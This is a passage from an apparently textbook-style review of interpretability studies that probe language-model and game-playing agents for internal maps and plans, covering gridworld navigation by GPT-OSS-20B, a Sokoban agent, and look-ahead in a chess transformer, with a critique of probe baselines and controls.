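In the grid task, Llama only predicted another agent's moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B choose the moves itself, and searched its activations for a map of the grid and a plan for crossing it. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They prompted it to play without training it on these grids, so any map or plan must come from its general training and the prompt.

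### The task

Before every move, the model receives the current grid as text, with one token per square, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It replies with UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT.

The whole grid is visible, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding the squares the agent had not yet seen, but the model then walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also headed for known dead ends and backtracked needlessly.

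The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and had one of six wall densities, from 0 for an open room to 1 for a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They capped each run at 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest path. They set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

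The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. As wall density increased, its accuracy fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Random moves are also less likely to be optimal in mazes. In an open room with the goal above and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, but in a maze without loops only one is. The model's 66.6% in mazes is therefore far above the 25% expected from random moves.

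### Rotated and reflected grids

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model depended on particular layouts by rotating each grid by 90°, reflecting it, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns) or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path. No measure changed significantly across 300 pairs of grids, and the lowest p-value for success or accuracy was 0.179. They conclude that the model's behaviour is driven by task-relevant information rather than incidental properties of a layout.

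This test can miss a bias, however. Suppose the model does better when the goal is on the right. Reflection then makes grids with the goal on the right harder and grids with the goal on the left easier. If the original set has about as many of each, the changes cancel out and the test shows no effect. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, would reveal such a bias if that average were larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

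### A key that opens nothing

Three other environments tested what the model does with a second object. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key. The model succeeded in all 100 runs and 98.7% of its moves were optimal, so it can evidently pursue a subgoal when the goal requires one.

The second environment has a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Non-optimal moves were rare, so those towards the key make up only about 2% of all its moves. The baseline for the 75% is perhaps 50%, because a non-optimal move chosen at random would often bring the agent closer to the key too.

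In the third environment, two equally short paths lead to the goal and the key lies on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference between the paths would pick it up about 50% of the time, but the model might favour one path even without a key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, but they don't report how often the agent then took the path where the key had been. On average, the runs with and without the key had only 65.6% of their squares in common. Two runs without a key might also differ this much, because the researchers sampled the model's output at a temperature of 0.7.

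The key also seemed to lower the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but that is a difference of only four runs in about 100 pairs, which could easily be chance.

Taking the path with the key doesn't show that the agent wants keys as well as the goal. That path takes no extra steps, so an agent that cared only about the goal could prefer it too. The detours in the second environment do take extra steps, but the model may have fetched the key there because it wrongly inferred from the prompt that it would need it. The prompt includes an explanation of how keys work, a warning that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and whether the agent is carrying a key.

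Another explanation is that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. Removing the instructions about keys from the prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model still moved toward the key, the association would have to come from its training.

### Reading a map from the end of the prompt

Arghal and colleagues looked for a map in the last three tokens of the prompt, which are formatting markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn. These tokens come after the grid, so attention heads can copy information about the grid to them. At these tokens, they recorded the residual stream in layers 7, 15 and 23 as vectors of 2,880 numbers.

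Their probe takes one such vector and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A fifth label, for squares outside the grid, lets the same probe handle all five grid sizes. Applying the probe to every square produces a decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues call a cognitive map.

A non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled squares with about 70% accuracy overall, and did best on 11×11 grids, with 75.7%. The overall accuracy is hard to interpret because, if it is simply the share of squares labelled correctly, a rule that uses no information from the network could match it. In the paper's example grids, a wall runs round the edge, which on an 11×11 grid accounts for 40 of the 121 squares. Labelling the edge as wall and everything else as open would be right for 119 squares in an open room, and for 87, or 72%, in a standard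 maze with 25 rooms and 24 openings between them.

The positions of the agent and the goal are much better evidence of a map. Depending on grid size, the probe correctly labelled 83–99% of goal squares and 72–100% of agent squares. It also gave these labels to several neighbouring squares, so the decoded positions are blurred. On average, the decoded goal was 0.78 steps from the real one on 7×7 grids and 2.33 steps away on 15×15 grids. For the agent, the errors were 1.04 and 1.62 steps. If goals are spread evenly over the grid, always guessing the centre would be off by an average of about 2.4 steps on 7×7 grids and 6.5 on 15×15 grids.

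The probe missed many more walls. Positions were easiest to read in layer 15, although layer 7 already had some information about the goal. By layer 23 the map was less accurate again.

### Why the linear probe did badly

A linear probe labelled only 39.1% of squares correctly. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but their probe setup could explain the result just as well.

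The probe receives the activation h and the coordinates x and y side by side. If it is linear, its score for "goal" minus its score for "open" has the form

s = w·h + ux + vy + b

Suppose the goal is at square L and square R is open in one grid, and the two are swapped in a second grid. To label both grids correctly, the probe must score L higher than R in the first and lower in the second. But the term w·h is the same for every square of a grid, so it cancels when we compare L with R. The rest of the score depends only on the coordinates, so the probe ranks L and R the same way in both grids and can't label both correctly.

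A linear probe of this form therefore cannot follow a goal that moves, even if the model encodes the goal's row and column in the simplest linear way. Linear readings of MemoryDT's first frame similarly failed because of the exclusive or. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for each side of a square, or predict the goal's row and column directly from h.

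Another result from Arghal and colleagues also suggests that the gap comes from the set-up. They trained probes to predict the number of steps to the goal, which doesn't require coordinates as an extra input. Before the model reasoned, the linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and the non-linear one by 3.16, but the linear probe explained slightly more of the variance (42% against 40%).

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the non-linear probes that read Othello-GPT's board may have computed the board themselves. That risk matters less here for the positions of the agent and the goal, because the probe's input does not include the grid, so it can locate the goal only if the activations contain the goal's position in some form.

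### When a wrong move is right on the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues next compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map as well as on the true grid. For this they reduced each blurred position to the single most likely square. Here is an invented case, with the true grid on the left and the decoded map on the right:

```
# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
# . . . . . #      # . . . . . #
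# . . . . . #      # . . . . G #
# . A . . G #      # . A . . . #
# . # # . . #      # . # # . . #
# . . . . . #      # . . . . . #
# # # # # # #      # # # # # # #
```

On the true grid, the goal is three steps to the right, so RIGHT is the only optimal move. On the decoded map, the goal is one row higher, so UP is also an optimal first move. If the model answers UP, Arghal and colleagues would attribute the mistake to an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

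The results for some of the grids were:

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Wall density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

In the last column, the decoded map appears to explain a large share of the mistakes, but some matches will occur by chance. In the example, UP, DOWN and LEFT are all mistakes on the true grid and one of them is optimal on the decoded map, so an agent that made its mistakes at random would match the map a third of the time. The 37.4% for mazes is barely above that. The 88.4% at low density is much higher, although it comes from the 5.5% of moves that were mistakes. To control for chance, one could shift the decoded goal by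 the same distance in a random direction and count the matches again.

If the model acts on the decoded map, that map should also predict its moves better than the true grid does. In most settings, it predicted them slightly worse. On 7×7 grids, about 1.3% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 8.6% only on the true grid. On 15×15 grids, both figures were about 13%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single square for each position discards some of what the model represents. The model may also have more accurate information at other tokens, especially the grid's own tokens.

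Arghal and colleagues report an average agreement score of 84%, but the score is hard to use. They define it as the share of moves that are optimal on both maps, yet the 91.5% they report for 7×7 grids is higher than the share of moves that are optimal on the decoded map, which is 90.1%.

A model can also make mistakes when it has read its surroundings correctly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked 18 systems to choose actions in text environments and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situations. One environment was BabyAI-Text, a text version of tasks built on MiniGrid. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Some of these actions were not really wrong, because the answer key left out some equally good ones, and the questions can't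 cover every fact that matters to a decision. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a wrong move comes from an incorrect map of the surroundings.

### Decoding the next ten moves

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the next ten moves the agent made. The probe receives the activations of three tokens from one layer, compresses each to 1,024 numbers, and passes them to a small four-layer transformer with one slot for each move. They trained the probe on 3,000 runs.

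This probe is powerful, and the model's input included the whole grid. If the activations contain the positions of the agent and the goal, the probe could work out a route by itself. For a goal three columns to the right and one row up, it could learn to output RIGHT three times and then UP, even if the model had represented no route. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, used linear probes for this reason. Its non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

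Arghal and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having the probe predict all ten moves at once, so that no prediction could depend on an earlier one. A probe that predicted one move at a time and had already predicted RIGHT twice could guess RIGHT again just because agents often keep going straight.

The probe could still plan a route, because all ten slots receive the same activations. For each slot, it could compute the same route from the positions of the agent and the goal, then output that slot's step. A four-layer transformer may well be able to do this, since three layers were enough for Fang and Rajan's networks.

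### How far ahead the decoder could predict

A prediction of the first N moves counts as correct only if every move matches. The activations came from just before or just after the model's reasoning.

| First N moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.31% | 53.92% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |

Beyond about eight moves, both scores were close to zero.

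The only baseline Arghal and colleagues report for this test is uniform guessing, which is very weak. Before reasoning, the score is 40% for one move and 13% for four. A decoder that predicted the first move correctly 40% of the time and each later move 69% of the time would get the same scores, since 0.40 × 0.69³ ≈ 0.13. If the agent keeps going in the same direction 69% of the time, a decoder could match these scores by identifying only the first move and repeating it. That rate is plausible because in an open room the agent can cross several squares before it has to turn, and in a standard maze it can turn only at every second square.

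Decoding even the first move doesn't require a plan. If the goal is above and to the right, a decoder using only that direction could guess between UP and RIGHT and be correct about half the time in an open room. The 40% accuracy before reasoning is lower than that.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses stricter comparisons to look for planning in ordinary text. It compares its probes with a baseline that uses only token frequency and, as a negative control, tests how well the probes predict upcoming tokens in general text. In a gridworld, the matching baseline would use how often agents go straight. One could also train the plan decoder on the true positions of the agent and the goal instead of the activations. If this decoder did equally well, the original result would not be evidence that the model represents a route.

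Arghal and colleagues also had the decoder predict how many moves were left. The median error was one step, which they take as consistent with a coarse plan. But the runs in this test averaged only 4.93 moves, so always answering "five" might not do much worse. The decoder predicted the exact number 15.7% of the time before reasoning and 18.9% after.

### Before and after the written reasoning

The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it. The agent and the goal also became harder to locate, but the next move became easier to predict. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider surroundings and longer plans towards the next action.

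The evidence is good for the next move but weaker for longer plans. Arghal and colleagues describe a test set of 300 runs, but their exact percentages give whole numbers of runs only if the set was smaller, such as 191 runs. If there were 191, the decoder would have predicted the first move correctly in 77 runs before reasoning and 103 after. It would have predicted the first four moves correctly in about 25 runs (13%) before reasoning and 17 (9%) after, a difference that could be due to chance.

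Unlike the map, distance to the goal mostly became easier to read after reasoning. The non-linear probe's average error fell from 3.16 steps to 2.67, although it explained slightly less of the variance. The linear probe improved on both measures. So the model may still track how far away the goal is when the goal's location has become harder to read.

The comparison is also between activations at different tokens. The causal mask keeps the activations from before the reasoning unchanged while the model writes, and later tokens can still attend to them and to the grid. The lower accuracy after reasoning means that less of the map is readable at the new tokens, but the network as a whole has not lost it.

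The same applies to the next move. Arghal and colleagues note that by the end of its reasoning, the model usually assigns a probability close to 1 to its chosen action. Yet the decoder predicted that action only 54% of the time. The model can retrieve the move from its written reasoning, so the tokens that the decoder reads don't have to contain it.

Other decisions are much easier to read in advance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. In two models and two benchmarks, linear probes predicted the decision with over 90% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning, and less accurately while it was reasoning. Adding a vector to the activations could change the decision. But this decision has only two outcomes, while the best move in a maze may depend on a long path, so the model may need its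 written reasoning to find that move.

### Swapping activations between grids

In an appendix, Arghal and colleagues report an activation patching experiment on 7×7 grids, which comes closer than probing to testing whether the model uses the map or the plan. They paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They kept only the pairs in which the model chose an optimal move on both grids, then copied activations from one run into the other.

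They separately patched the text of the whole grid, only the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but patching every layer at once always changed it. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that information about the grid is spread across layers, so changing one layer has too little effect. The probes found the clearest map in layer 15, at the tokens before the reasoning. Replacing the activations there with those from a grid with a different solution did not change the move, so the model doesn't depend only on the map there. It can probably read the original grid again from the text.

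Patching every layer at the grid's tokens has nearly the same effect as giving the model the other grid, so the move should change, and the success of this patch is not very informative. The experiment also copied whole activations rather than editing the decoded map or moves, so it doesn't test whether moving the goal on the map, or changing the third move of a plan, would alter the route.

Editing one layer can change the next move of a network that has to keep track of its position internally. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, researchers edited layer 11 of TaxiGPT, the transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides, by subtracting the feature for the taxi's current intersection and adding the feature for another. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that led to the destination from the new intersection, compared with 8.0% when they used random intersection features. TaxiGPT's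 input gives the origin and the moves so far but not the current intersection, whereas GPT-OSS-20B can look up the agent's position in the text at any time.

### Other evidence from language models

Few mechanistic studies have examined spatial reasoning in language models, as *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) notes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tests language models on grid mazes but examines only their behaviour. No one seems to have repeated Arghal and colleagues' probing on another model or published a detailed reply.

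*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* compares versions of GPT-2 that were trained specifically for grids, but in different ways. The version that learned to predict steps in random walks developed a map-like representation, which the researchers examined with interventions. They found that the networks had learned two fundamentally different algorithms. The training task can apparently determine how a network represents space, even when the architecture is the same and the grids are similar.

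A general language model may not need a complete map. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships that followed from them. They swapped parts of the activations between prompts and found that the models mostly stored separate links and combined them when a question required it, instead of building one overall structure beforehand.

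GPT-OSS-20B might handle a grid similarly, by looking up neighbouring squares as it reasons. The coarse positions at the end of the prompt would then be a rough summary, and the model would find the route while writing. This would fit both the poor decoding of walls and the failure of the single-layer patches, but the tasks are too different for Qin and colleagues' result to establish whether GPT-OSS-20B works this way. Blocking the model's attention to the grid once it starts to reason would test the idea. If the model could still find its way through mazes, it would have to be using information it had gathered before it began to write.

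## What it takes to show that a network has a plan

The most thorough case for a plan inside a gridworld agent comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a recurrent convolutional network, not a transformer, that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, using rewards. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This is stricter than the definition of a plan used so far, which doesn't require evaluation.

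### Sokoban and the agent

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. This version has an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for each step.

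The network takes the whole board as input. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and it runs three updates (called "ticks") of all the layers before each move. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues looked for two properties of each square:

- the direction in which the agent will next step onto it
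- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each property has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent (A) has to push a box (B) two squares to the right, onto a target (T):

```
A B . T
```

The box's square and the empty square both have the box label "right", because the agent will push the box to the right from each of them. The target has the box label "never", because the box stays there.

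A linear probe received the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and predicted that square's label. Most squares are "never", so a probe could be very accurate without finding a single route. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and R is the share of the true cases it finds. The macro score averages the five labels equally. Calculated from their results for each label, the scores on episodes from new levels were:

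| Property | Agent's activations, one square | Raw input, one square | Raw input, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box's next push | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the three layers.

They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. Probes that used a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The agent seems to store its plan as a set of arrows on a map, so a decoder that looks for a list of upcoming moves, like the one Arghal and colleagues used on GPT-OSS-20B, may not be the best way to find it.

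### How the arrows develop

The decoded arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes, often several at once, grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles a search from both ends. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the agent replaced this route with a longer one.

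The arrows also joined boxes to targets when the researchers removed the agent from the board. When they added a wall across a route mid-episode, a new route appeared, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes kept to the old route. These individual examples from handmade levels suggest that the agent evaluates its routes, but they do not show how reliably it does so.

A more systematic experiment made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did.

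Another set of levels had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14.

### Making the agent take the long way round

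To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. The edit at square (x, y) was

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

where g holds the square's 32 numbers and w_k is the probe's weight vector for label k. They used 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. At every step they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path, until the agent stepped onto it. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box.

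An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route, which it wouldn't normally take. The control used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples they show, the decoded arrows switched to the longer route as well.

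### Five tests and their false positives

This work combines five tests, and a network without a plan could pass any one of them.

Showing that a network has a plan requires at least decoding its actions beyond the next one, but a network that follows a fixed routine would also pass this test. MemoryDT's routine varies only in the turn, so a probe given only the step number can predict five of its six actions. Sokoban levels differ too much for a single routine to solve them.

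Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input and one trained on an untrained network shows whether the trained network has added anything. A raw-input probe that uses only one square can be too easy to beat, because a network could do better merely by copying a description of the surroundings into every square. An untrained copy of the network would be a fairer comparison, because its layers also mix information between squares. Bush and colleagues did not probe an untrained copy, but they did probe copies of the agent saved early in training. The scores rose as training went on, but the labels also changed, since they describe what the agent itself goes on to do.

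A probe that is too weak to plan can't be working out the route itself. The one-square probe has only 160 weights (32 numbers × 5 labels) and can't trace a path across the board. But the network may not have chosen a route either. It could store the best direction to push a box from every square, and the probe would still read the correct directions along the route the agent later took. Squares where a push would make sense but never happens can show whether the network has chosen a route, because only then could the probe correctly label them "never".

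The most convincing test is to edit the network and see whether its later behaviour changes as predicted, but the edit may not represent what the researcher thinks it does. Even random vectors sent the agent the long way round about 30% of the time. Walls are also always labelled "never", so the "never" vector may partly represent "wall", and adding it could make the short path look blocked. Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

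The corridor levels provide better evidence. Without extra steps, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. Bush and colleagues then marked the corridor entrance with the vector for "the agent will step in here", without changing anything at the near box. This edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. An edit about where the agent would walk later therefore changed what it did with the box beforehand.

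We would expect a search to improve with more computation, but slow communication can produce the same improvement. The network's convolutions pass detailed information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a box at the end of a long corridor takes more ticks to reach the entrance. This is true even if the network only follows a rule such as "don't block a corridor with a box in it". The decoded routes improved along with the results, which gives some support to the search explanation. Most transformers have a fixed number of layers, so this test has no direct equivalent for them unless the model can write out its reasoning.

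### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Earlier evidence does come from a transformer, the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. It learned to predict the results of a search program, but they ran it without any external search.

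The experiments use about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that the network solves and a smaller version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, the target square of the third move.

They tested this by patching in activations from slightly altered boards, one square at a time. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss them. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect among the other squares averaged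 0.55.

An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the single attention weight between these squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

A square like h4 might also matter because the threat there is already visible. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece. They blocked the heads for the piece that would make the third move from attending to that move's target square. In 60% of the longer puzzles, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from that square.

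The evidence covers one line of play in puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead, and the selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

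Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran each layer's activations through the network's output stage to find the layer's top-ranked move. In 8,648 puzzles, this move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong at the final output. These puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention weight still lowered the odds of the correct move.

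In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, so they steered its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't looked ahead, and finding look-ahead isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Structure that is there before training

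Jenner and colleagues' untrained copy did far worse than the trained network, but untrained copies don't always. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the comparison on a problem with a known answer. It used small two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols from each. The transformer sees only the symbols, but the researcher knows the states and the probability of every move between them.

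X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. If the clusters correspond to the states, the frequencies of these moves should match the true transition probabilities between the states. The table gives the mismatch as a KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
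|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, probably because its residual stream carries the latest symbol, which usually reveals the state. A comparison with shuffled labels alone would not have shown this, and would have suggested that the network had learned the hidden states. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols partly revealed the state.

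Probes for the ideal estimate of the current state were even less informative. In the easy version, they explained 92.5% of the variance in the trained network, but they did not do reliably better than in an untrained network, and using only the last four symbols worked about as well.

A network can still use structure that existed before training. X replaced the trained network's activation with the average for a chosen state and measured the mismatch between the network's prediction and the correct one for that state. In the easy version, the mismatch fell from 0.785 to 0.323, whereas the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. Separate tests are therefore needed for whether training created a representation and whether the network uses it. The networks were tiny, and X told the clustering method how many states to find, which nobody could do for a large language model.

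The same problem can arise in a gridworld. If an untrained transformer receives the agent's coordinates, its activations will contain them, so a probe may be able to read the agent's position, and anything that follows from it, even though the network has learned nothing.

### When position gives away the next turn

In most grids, much can be worked out from the agent's position alone. Suppose an open 5×5 grid always has its goal in the top right corner, and columns x and rows y are counted from 0 at the bottom left. The distance to the goal is 8 − x − y, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly from a network that encodes only position. The best move is always up or right. If the goal is in the centre instead, a linear probe on position alone can't explain any of the variation in distance. Moving the goal can therefore distinguish a network that encodes distance from one that encodes only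 position.

A probe for the next turn can fail in the same way. Suppose a transformer can find its way through many grids, but a researcher trains the probe only on this one, where the agent starts at A in some episodes and at B in others:

```
# # # # # # # # #
# . . . G . . . #
# # . # # # . # #
# # . # # # . # #
# # A # # # B # #
# # # # # # # # #
```

The agent walks up from both A and B, then turns right if it started at A and left if it started at B. Numbering the columns from 0, A is in column 2 and B is in column 6, so the score 4 − x, where x is the column number, is 2 in A's corridor and −2 in B's. A probe that reads only the column and predicts "right" when this score is positive will be correct every time, including in new episodes on this grid.

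Moving the goal to either end of the top row exposes the probe, because the same corridor then requires different turns. A probe that reads the goal's side would still pass, so, as with the T-shaped corridor, the researcher also needs a grid with a detour:

```
# # # # # # # # #
# . . . . . . . #
# G # # # # # . #
# # . . . . . . #
# # . # # # . # #
# # . # # # . # #
# # A # # # B # #
# # # # # # # # #
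```

The goal is on the left, but the only way to reach it is to turn right and go round. Here is what each probe would answer, with mistakes marked ✗:

| Grid | Start | Correct turn | Probe that reads the column | Probe that reads the goal's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the middle | A | right | right | right |
| Goal in the middle | B | left | left | left |
| Goal at the left end | A | left | right ✗ | left |
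| Goal at the left end | B | left | left | left |
| Goal at the right end | A | right | right | right |
| Goal at the right end | B | right | left ✗ | right |
| Detour | A | right | right | left ✗ |
| Detour | B | right | left ✗ | left ✗ |

The test set should also include a mirror image of the detour grid, because otherwise a probe that always predicted a right turn would do well on the detours. The researcher should check that the agent takes the correct turn in every grid, since otherwise the probe might fail only because the agent chose the wrong turn. If the probe passes on all of these grids, the researcher can edit the activations it reads to test whether the agent's turn depends on them.
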